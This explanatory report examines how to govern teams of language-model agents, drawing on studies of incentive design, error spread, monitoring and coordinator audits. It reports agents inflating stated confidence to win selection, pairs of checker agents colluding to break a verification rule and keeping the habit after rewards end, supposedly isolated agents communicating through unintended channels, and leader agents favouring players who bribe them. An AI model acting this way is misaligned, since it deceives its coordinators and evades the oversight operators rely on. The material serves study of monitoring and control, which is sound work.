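Coordinators often have to rely on what agents tell them. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of six language-model agents. Each agent prepares an answer and rates its confidence in it from 0 to 1. The coordinator selects the two agents that report the highest confidence, and agents benefit from being selected.

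The usual way to encourage honest probabilities is to penalize the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, as the Brier score does. If an agent overstates its confidence by d, its average penalty rises by ηd², where η is the weight of the penalty. But crossing the cutoff brings the whole benefit of selection, b, at once. An agent that can cross it by overstating its confidence by d therefore gains if

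b > ηd².

If selection is worth 0.05 and η is 1, an agent can exaggerate by up to 0.22 and still benefit. Making the penalty ten times larger reduces this limit to 0.07, but no finite penalty removes the incentive for agents very close to the cutoff.

When selection was the only reward, agents raised their stated confidence by an average of 0.218, and 95.8% of those eligible crossed the cutoff. With the penalty, the average increase was 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed.

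Zhou and colleagues fix this by subtracting the value of selection from the agent's payment, leaving only the score for honesty. A fuller version also rewards selected agents for correct answers and charges them for the value others lose by not being selected, as in the auction for a loading slot. The coordinator checks a random sample of answers, including some from agents it didn't select. If it checks one in ten, it counts each result ten times. This keeps the average incentive the same but makes individual payments more variable.

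The researchers tested both versions with a tool that showed agents the expected payoff of each possible report. The share of agents crossing the cutoff fell from 75.3% with the penalty alone to 2.1% with the simple version and 0.8% with the full one. But the simple version selected the same agents as honest reports would have in 92.5% of cases, and the full version in 85.5%, so the extra charges weren't clearly worthwhile.

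Both versions use a coordinator to select agents and payments to change their objectives. They also require the coordinator to know what being selected is worth to each agent. If an agent's owner secretly earns a bonus whenever the agent is selected, the incentive to exaggerate near the cutoff returns.

Agents also have to recognize when honesty is in their interest. The Boston mechanism, a method of assigning school places, fills each school first with students who ranked it first. If a student tries for a popular school and fails, their second choice may already be full, so they can do better by ranking a safer school first. Under deferred acceptance, all places are provisional until the process ends, so students lose nothing by giving their true order.

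In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), language-model agents misreported extensively under the Boston mechanism and were more truthful under deferred acceptance. But *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) found that all four model families it tested still misreported under deferred acceptance. It therefore studies changes to both the rule and the interface, such as the order in which agents act and what they can see at each choice.

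Rules for honest reporting don't stop agents from manipulating a market in other ways. Manheim describes electricity markets in which a program with known criteria sets producers' output and prices. An owner can schedule maintenance on its power plants or lines to move prices in its favour, as Enron did legally. The maintenance changes how much electricity is available, even if every bid is honest.

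*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) points out that a marketplace penalizing dishonest sellers has only unreliable complaints as evidence, and that a penalty calculated to deter a rational cheat may not affect a language model.

### When the centre is wrong

A coordinator in the middle of a team can spread its own mistakes to everyone. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model how one false claim spreads through a team. Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i relies on the claim in the current round. In the next round, this becomes

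(1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)[1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ)],

where the product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads.

- β is the chance that reading one message from an agent that relies on the claim leads the reader to rely on it.
- δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim during a round.

For example, if β is 0.37 and an agent reads messages from two colleagues who both rely on the claim, the agent's chance of adopting the claim is 1 − 0.63², or about 60%.

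While few agents rely on the claim, it grows by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ(A) per round. A is a table of who reads whose messages, and ρ(A), its spectral radius, measures how strongly the network multiplies a claim as it circulates. The claim therefore keeps spreading if

βρ(A) > δ.

In a mesh of five agents, each agent's messages reach the other four, so ρ(A) is 4. In a star, a hub exchanges messages with four workers who don't read one another's. A claim goes from the hub to four workers, who each send it back, so two rounds multiply it by 4, and ρ(A) is √4, or 2.

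Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ to 20 trials of five rounds for each network. Adding ρ(A) for their networks gives:

| Network of five agents | β | δ | ρ(A) | βρ(A) | Agents reached after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.670 | 0 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Mesh | 0.370 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98.2% |
| One-way chain | 0.920 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92.0% |

A network that doesn't meet the condition for growth isn't necessarily safe. In the chain, ρ(A) is zero because messages never return to an earlier agent, so a claim can't reinforce itself. The claim still reached nearly everyone because each agent passed it to the next.

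The fitted values also reflect copying more than belief, because these trials used a random codeword and counted an agent as affected if it repeated the word. A codeword is neither true nor false, so agents had little reason to drop it, which may be why δ is close to zero.

Another experiment used a plausible but outdated notice about a data source. In two systems with a hub, the infection rate was 100% when the notice started at the hub. When it started with a worker, the hub mostly didn't pass it on, and the rate was 9.7% in one system and 15.9% in the other.

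This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that a central check reduces omissions and contradictions. A hub helps the team when it tests workers' claims before passing them on, but harms it when it relays or introduces a false claim. The orchestrators that rejected correct publication dates were also checking claims, so a hub needs evidence from outside its own memory to check them well.

Making one agent a reviewer isn't enough to stop errors from spreading. In tests of six systems, some with reviewers, the notice reached every agent in five of them. Xie and colleagues therefore added a program that splits each message into separate claims and compares them with confirmed facts. It returns contradicted claims to the sender for correction and can look up uncertain ones. In a star network, 80% of agents ended up relying on a planted error without the program, compared with 18% under light checking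 and 4% under strict checking.

The checks lowered β from 0.42 to 0.07 and 0.04. But δ was then zero, so the condition for growth still held, and the model predicts that errors would still spread, but slowly. Longer tasks could therefore end with more errors than these tests suggest. Strict checking also used about 58,000 tokens for each usable, error-free result, compared with 21,000 for light checking.

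Blocking false claims mattered more than detecting them. When the program checked claims but couldn't block them or send them back, only 3.1% of runs ended without the planted error, about the same as the 2.2% with no checks.

Changing agents' objectives can also spread a central mistake to all of them. For example, tolls based on a bad traffic forecast kept every driver off a useful shortcut. A toll that varies with traffic avoids this problem.

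### A fine that increased lateness

A charge can also change what people believe about an act. In *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini report an experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., but some came late and a teacher had to wait. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child collected at least 10 minutes late. They dropped the fine 12 weeks later.

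The table shows the average number of late pickups per centre each week.

| | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

One explanation is that the fine gave parents information. Their contract didn't mention lateness, so they might have feared that a centre would eventually exclude their child. The fine suggested that 10 shekels was the worst that would happen. Lateness rose over several weeks, as if parents were testing this, and removing the fine didn't restore the old uncertainty.

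Another explanation is that parents had felt obliged not to impose on the teachers, but then began to treat lateness as a service they could buy at a low price. Parents rarely came more than half an hour late, and half an hour of babysitting cost 7.5 to 10 shekels.

Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a very large fine would have stopped parents from coming late, and they don't claim that all fines work this way. In *Discussion of 'Behavioral Economics'* (2005), the economist Ariel Rubinstein criticizes how their data was collected. In passages quoted by Econlib, he objects that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he wasn't allowed to talk to the teachers.

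In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the experiment with records for each family, and the managers agreed to take calls from Rubinstein. Lateness rose again under the fine and rose further after the fine ended. It rose most among families who had often been late before. The second study makes a simple recording error less likely, but the same researchers ran both studies in similar places.

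Evidence from other settings is mixed. In survey experiments that described the day-care situation, people said that a fine would make them less likely to be late, and that they would return to their old behaviour when the fine ended. But people may not do what they say they would.

*Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) combined experiments in which 2,894 farmers, fishers and other resource users made 44,540 decisions. Payments increased conservation, and after the payments ended, conservation on average didn't fall below its original level. The researchers caution that weaknesses in the experiments may limit how far the result applies.

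*Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) reports that one in seven of 513 vaccine-hesitant adults were willing to be vaccinated without payment, but not when asked to consider a payment. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* concludes that early studies often found such effects, but later work shows that incentives succeed in many cases.

The day-care result is therefore a reason to test a small fine before relying on it, especially where people already restrain themselves out of duty or uncertainty. But it is weak evidence against charges in general. Road tolls in Stockholm and New York, for example, reduced traffic.

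### Habits that outlast an incentive

Language-model agents can also keep a habit after its reward ends. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that checked each other's work. A rule required them to reject any work whose full record they hadn't seen, but their message channel was too small to send that record. They earned points for correctly judging whether the work was sound, so they usually earned more by ignoring the rule and accepting the work, and many pairs learned to do so.

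After a notice that the rewards had stopped, pairs of agents still broke the rule together in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes, depending on which of three models they used. Penalizing each violation had no significant effect. Adding a message that explained the penalty greatly reduced violations for only one model.

Replacing one agent didn't reliably fix the problem either. Without the reward, the newcomer followed the rule, but its partner often kept breaking it. With the reward still in place, joint violations returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer used a different model.

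Erasing both agents' memories ended the habit, as did enlarging the channel so that they could follow the rule. They then accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. The habit had formed because a coordinator had set a rule that the agents couldn't follow, and correcting that mistake worked better than changing the rewards.

### Model updates and shared weaknesses

An update can undo either fix, because a new version of a model may respond differently to the same reward or instruction. Reid and colleagues say any agent needs re-testing after a software update. Hu and colleagues' results suggest why, since an agent's model predicted its contributions in the new game better than its experience with fixed cooperators did.

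Agents built on the same model may also fail on the same inputs. Suppose five agents check each payment for fraud, and each misses 10% of frauds. All five would miss only one fraud in 100,000 if their mistakes were independent, but one in ten if they all missed the same frauds. Their agreement would then make the result look reliable.

Using different models reduces this risk but may not remove it, because their developers often use similar training data and methods. A check that doesn't depend on a language model, such as comparing a payment with a bank record, can catch errors that all the models share.

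| Stress | Damage to objective editing | Repair | Damage to a coordinator | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | Defectors exploit trained cooperators | Charge everyone for the harmful act | Newcomers don't follow the rule | Teach the rule, or protect only those who join |
| Gaming | Agents improve the measure but not the result | Reward the group's result and avoid sharp thresholds | Agents send false reports | Cancel the gain from lying and audit at random |
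| Central errors | A wrong charge misleads everyone | Vary the charge with use | The hub spreads a false claim | Check claims against outside evidence and block false ones |
| Changed motives | A small fine makes the act seem acceptable | Test the fine first | Agents keep habits formed under a bad rule | Correct the rule or clear their memory |
| Updates and shared weaknesses | A new model responds differently | Re-test after each update | Similar checkers miss the same errors | Use different models and other kinds of checks |

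## Who has to watch what under each fix?

Both fixes need supervision once they are running. Changing the agents' objectives means a supervisor has to check whether each agent pursues what the designer intended and whether their combined behaviour produces a good result. A toll changes objectives from outside, so the authority can mostly ignore what drivers want and watch which roads they use. With a coordinator, the agents can keep their own objectives, but someone has to check the coordinator.

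### Six supervision tasks

| Task | Edited rewards or prompts | Tolls | Coordinators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting access | Each agent's prompt or training | The resource, a record of its use and a way to collect payment | A channel to each agent and control over what it allocates |
| Checking the design | Test the agents alone and together | Estimate the harm and how users will respond | Test the rules, including with false reports and missing agents |
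| Monitoring behaviour | What each agent does and how the group fares | Use, evasion and diversion to other resources | Its decisions, and agents that bypass it |
| Handling appeals | Correct the outcome, then perhaps retrain the agent | Refund a wrong charge | Reverse a decision, which may affect other agents |
| Revising the fix | Rewrite or retrain, then re-test | Change the price | Change the rules for everyone at once |
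| Assigning responsibility | Whoever sets the objectives | Whoever sets and collects the toll | Whoever runs the coordinator, and the owners of agents that mislead it |

In August 2026 the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, published a guide to several of these tasks for the country's industry department. The guide, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), recommends testing all the agents together over many rounds, set up as they will be in use. Testers should begin with a few agents that can do little, then add more. They should repeat each test, because the same starting point can lead to different results. They should also cause faults deliberately, for example by removing an agent or corrupting a message, to see whether the damage spreads.

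Appeals are hardest when a decision has already affected someone else. In one of the guide's examples, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000, then cuts the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to pay more than $10,000. The company can't simply cancel, because the seller is also party to the deal, so it has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. A second check just before the purchase would have prevented the mistake, and a cooling-off period would have made it easier to undo.

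Responsibility can be unclear even with good records. Reid and colleagues separate cases where the record is incomplete from cases where it is complete but the decisive step is hard to find. Better logs and analysis help with both. But some harm has no decisive step, because it results from many actions that were each reasonable. For example, no single driver causes the jam on the two roads. An organisation has to decide in advance who will answer for such harm.

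### An illustration with 20 agents

Suppose a company runs 20 agents. If it edits their objectives, it has to check 20 objectives and 20 · 19 / 2 = 190 pairs of agents that might interact badly. If it adds a coordinator instead, it has to check the coordinator and its 20 links to the agents, but a coordinator failure can affect all 20 agents.

Suppose that each of the 20 agents' edited objectives has a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, independently of the others, and that the coordinator has the same chance. If a wrong objective spoils only its own agent's work and a wrong coordinator spoils every agent's work, either fix spoils the work of 0.2 agents on average. But the chance of at least one mistake is 18% with the edited objectives and 1% with the coordinator, so the company has to choose between a more likely small failure and a less likely failure of everything.

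Checking edited objectives takes more work than the number of pairs suggests. Reid and colleagues warned in 2025 that individually safe agents may not be safe as a group. Some failures occur only among three or more agents, and 20 agents can form 1,140 groups of three and over a million groups of two or more. An objective that works in one situation can also fail in another.

Counting links also understates how much supervision the coordinator needs. Its decisions depend on combinations of messages, any of which may be false, and the agents can affect one another without using the links. In a public experiment called the AI Village, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, which others took as proof that the list existed. Reid and colleagues say that four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly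 told them it didn't exist. A supervisor who read only messages could have missed how the file misled the agents.

Agents may also communicate through channels that nobody meant to give them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another. Checking agents one at a time can miss such group behaviour.

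### Monitoring the whole group

Splitting monitoring between teams can hide a pattern that affects all the groups of agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a company with 45 customer-service agents in three groups of 15. A separate team monitors each group, and nobody compares the results.

Suppose three groups each handle 1,000 cases a day and normally grant refunds in 10% of them. If the cases are independent, each group's daily number of refunds varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 9.5. A team that wants few false alarms might set its alarm three standard deviations above normal, at 129 refunds. If every group grants 118, no alarm goes off. But someone who sees all 3,000 cases will count 354 refunds instead of 300. Under the same rule, the alarm for the total would be set at 350, so it would go off.

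*Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents' normal behavior drifts as they interact, which makes a fixed baseline useless, and develops monitoring that adapts to the drift. But an adaptive baseline may come to treat a slow, harmful change as normal, so a supervisor could pair it with fixed limits, such as a daily cap on total refunds.

Checking every step can take a lot of computation, especially if another language model has to judge each one. *AgentSoV* (2026) therefore studies where to place a limited number of monitors so that they can still trace a fault to its source. A coordinator is an obvious place for one because it handles messages from every agent, but a monitor there misses anything that bypasses the coordinator.

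Human reviewers can become a bottleneck too. If 20 agents each ask for approval 15 times an hour and each request takes two minutes to review, the company needs ten reviewers. Overloaded reviewers start to trust the agents too much and approve requests by reflex. Reid and colleagues suggest letting automatic rules handle minor, reversible actions and reserving human review for the rest. They also suggest adding known errors to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. Reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent or undo its work, or they can notice a problem without being able to prevent the harm.

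### Who owns the agents?

So far, the company has owned all 20 agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three levels of governance by the rules that all the interacting agents share.

| Level | Who sets common rules | Whose objectives an operator can edit | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular: one organisation | The organisation | Those of all the agents | Objectives, permissions, tests of the whole system, shutdown |
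| Federated: several organisations under an agreement | The members or a platform | Those of its own agents | Prices, quotas, common message formats, joint tests, shared logs, dispute procedures, automatic pauses |
| Open: no central authority | Nobody, though some may adopt voluntary standards | Those of its own agents | Limits on its own agents' tools and spending, distrust of strangers, voluntary identity checks |

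An organisation can be wrong about its level. A shop may test its sales agent assuming that customers are people, but a customer may send an agent instead. The shop then has an agent in its system that it neither designed nor controls.

An operator can't change the prompt or training of another organisation's agent, and usually can't inspect them either. An agreement can require every member to give its agents certain objectives, but someone still has to verify that each member complies.

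Voluntary restraint is also a poor substitute, because an organisation that holds back loses out to the others. Suppose ten firms share 1,000 calls a day to an online service, and each firm's agents would use 200 a day if they could. At a steady rate, the calls run out after 12 hours and each firm gets 100. If one firm tells its agents to aim for 100 a day, the calls last about 38 minutes longer, and that firm gets about 53 calls while each of the others gets about 105.

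The service's operator could solve this problem without access to any agent, by charging for each call or setting a quota. Reid and colleagues list pricing, quotas and rationing among the controls for shared resources. A price changes the objectives even of agents the operator doesn't own, much as a road authority can charge cars it doesn't own. But pricing works only if the operator controls the resource and the agents or their owners care about the bill.

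In open environments, the operator may not know who owns each agent. Security researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, traced its more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 agents each. An owner can get around a per-agent quota by registering more agents, and an agent can escape a bad reputation by returning under a new name. A flat price per use is harder to avoid this way, because splitting use across several identities doesn't reduce the total bill.

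Reid and colleagues based their guide on published research and conversations with companies. They don't measure how well the controls work or recommend one set for everyone. In mid-2026 they found that companies rarely connected their agents on purpose, except in coding tools where one agent directs others. Much of the advice about agents from different organisations is therefore for systems that few companies have tried yet.

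Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI: A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety* that even an owner shouldn't rely on having set the right objective, because training can give a model goals its developer didn't intend. They would add outside rules on who may act, what others can observe, which actions carry a penalty and how evidence is reviewed. Supervisors would then have less need to know an agent's real goals, but they would have to trust whoever enforces the rules.

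### Auditing the coordinator

A coordinator may favour some agents over others, or apply its rules so badly that the group would do better without it. *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) tested both risks in 4,320 five-player games. Each round, every player received 10 points and could contribute some to a common pool. Each contributed point gave every player 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points, depending on the game. One player, the leader, could fine the others.

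In some games, the players could also offer the leader private payments. The leader could accept a payment and still fine the player who made it. The researchers told all the language-model players, including the leader, to maximise their own final payoff. They told some leaders to maximise the group's earnings as well, and others to put the group's earnings first if the two aims conflicted.

The table shows the average fines that leaders using GPT-5.6 Luna imposed on players who contributed nothing, when the other players couldn't see the leader's record.

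| Leader's instructions | Player offered no payment | Player offered a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| Own payoff and the group's earnings | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| The group's earnings first | 2.3 | 0.7 |

Even leaders told to put the group first went easier on players who offered payments. Allowing payments reduced the group's earnings by 5.5% to 8.4%, depending on the leader's instructions. The payments only moved points between players, so the loss came from lower contributions and, under leaders told to consider only their own payoff, higher fines.

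Claude Haiku 5.5 players rarely offered payments, and its leaders didn't go easier on those who did. But when the game allowed payments, leaders told to consider only their own payoff raised fines by about 26%, contributions fell, and the group earned 11.5% less. Fines destroy points, so a leader who resists bribes can still leave the group worse off. An auditor therefore has to check both the coordinator's honesty and how its decisions affect the group.

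Publishing the leader's record was not a reliable remedy. In games where everyone could see past contributions, offers to the leader, its replies and its fines, GPT leaders still favoured players who paid them. Adding a scripted player that never contributed and offered the leader one point a round reduced earnings in the GPT groups by 15% to 19% when the record was private, and by 20% to 26% when it was public.

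The public record may have shown other players that they could pay instead of contributing. With the scripted player present, average offers to GPT leaders were twice as high when the record was public if the leader considered only its own payoff, and four times as high if it had also been told to maximise the group's earnings. Offers were small in both cases. Players could see the leader's conduct but could not replace the leader or cancel a fine.

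The experiment suggests that a coordinator shouldn't gain from the agents it judges, and that an auditor should be able to overturn its decisions. Because the experiment gave every leader a private interest, it doesn't show how often an ordinary orchestrator would take payments.

### Who may change the rules?

An operator that can change a coordinator's rules without anyone else's approval can change them in its own favour. For instance, a marketplace that also sells its own goods could rank them above competitors' goods. Members of a shared system can limit this by agreeing on who must approve a change and how much notice to give.

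People outside the system may also want a say. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes letting people affected by an agent vote to halt it, and enforcing their decision through a signed licence for computing power. It recognises that a commercial platform may have little reason to give outsiders this vote, especially if doing so also exposes the platform to liability.

A record of the rules makes secret changes harder. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues published the rules of their market experiment and kept an enforcement log that allowed only additions and used digital fingerprints to reveal tampering. But some rules work better if agents don't know every detail. Reid and colleagues advise hiding the level of use that triggers an automatic pause, so that agents can't stay just below it. An independent auditor could see the hidden level and check that the operator applies it consistently.

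### What the logs reveal

The records that make a coordinator accountable can also expose its users. A toll authority needs a record of who used a road and when, which reveals people's movements. An orchestrator's log may contain whole conversations, including customers' names, plans and finances.

Telling agents to keep information private isn't enough. Reid and colleagues cite a test in which language models summarising meetings revealed private information about 40% of the time, despite explicit instructions not to. Their guide suggests giving agents placeholders instead of real names and account numbers. A separate program fills in the real values only for recipients allowed to see them. An agent can also prove that a buyer has enough money without revealing the balance.

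When several organisations share a log, each can sign the entries about its own agents. A signature shows who vouched for an entry and makes later changes easier to detect, but the entry may have been false from the start.

Agents may also use a shared log to collude against the public. Baltaji and Varshney cite an experiment by Shi and colleagues in which agents colluded less when they could see less of their past interactions. Competing sellers that can read one another's full records can punish price cuts more easily. A coordinator could therefore give auditors the full log and agents only what they need for their next decision.

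### What happens when the coordinator stops?

Agents with edited objectives can keep working if their designer goes out of business, but there may be nobody left to correct them. If a toll ends, the old prices return and congestion may too, as it largely did in Stockholm after the city's toll trial. The effect of losing a coordinator depends on what the agents do without it.

At the doorway, both agents might wait forever for a signal. A fixed rule, such as "northbound traffic goes first", would let them continue without the coordinator if both already know the rule and can tell when to use it.

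An orchestrator can create the opposite problem if its subagents keep working after it stops. Reid and colleagues recommend that it pass any shutdown order on to its subagents. It should also give each one a time limit in case the order never arrives. With a limit of one hour, an abandoned subagent can do at most another hour of unsupervised work. Saved copies of earlier stages let the operator return to a point before the failure, but restoring one can't undo a payment or message that has already left the organisation.

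When agents from many organisations use the same public services, no single operator can stop them all. Financial exchanges can pause trading when prices move too sharply, but a failure among agents could spread across marketplaces, identity services and tool directories with different owners. Reid and colleagues found no body that had brought these operators together to agree on a joint pause. They also say it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted other organisations' agents to prevent further harm.
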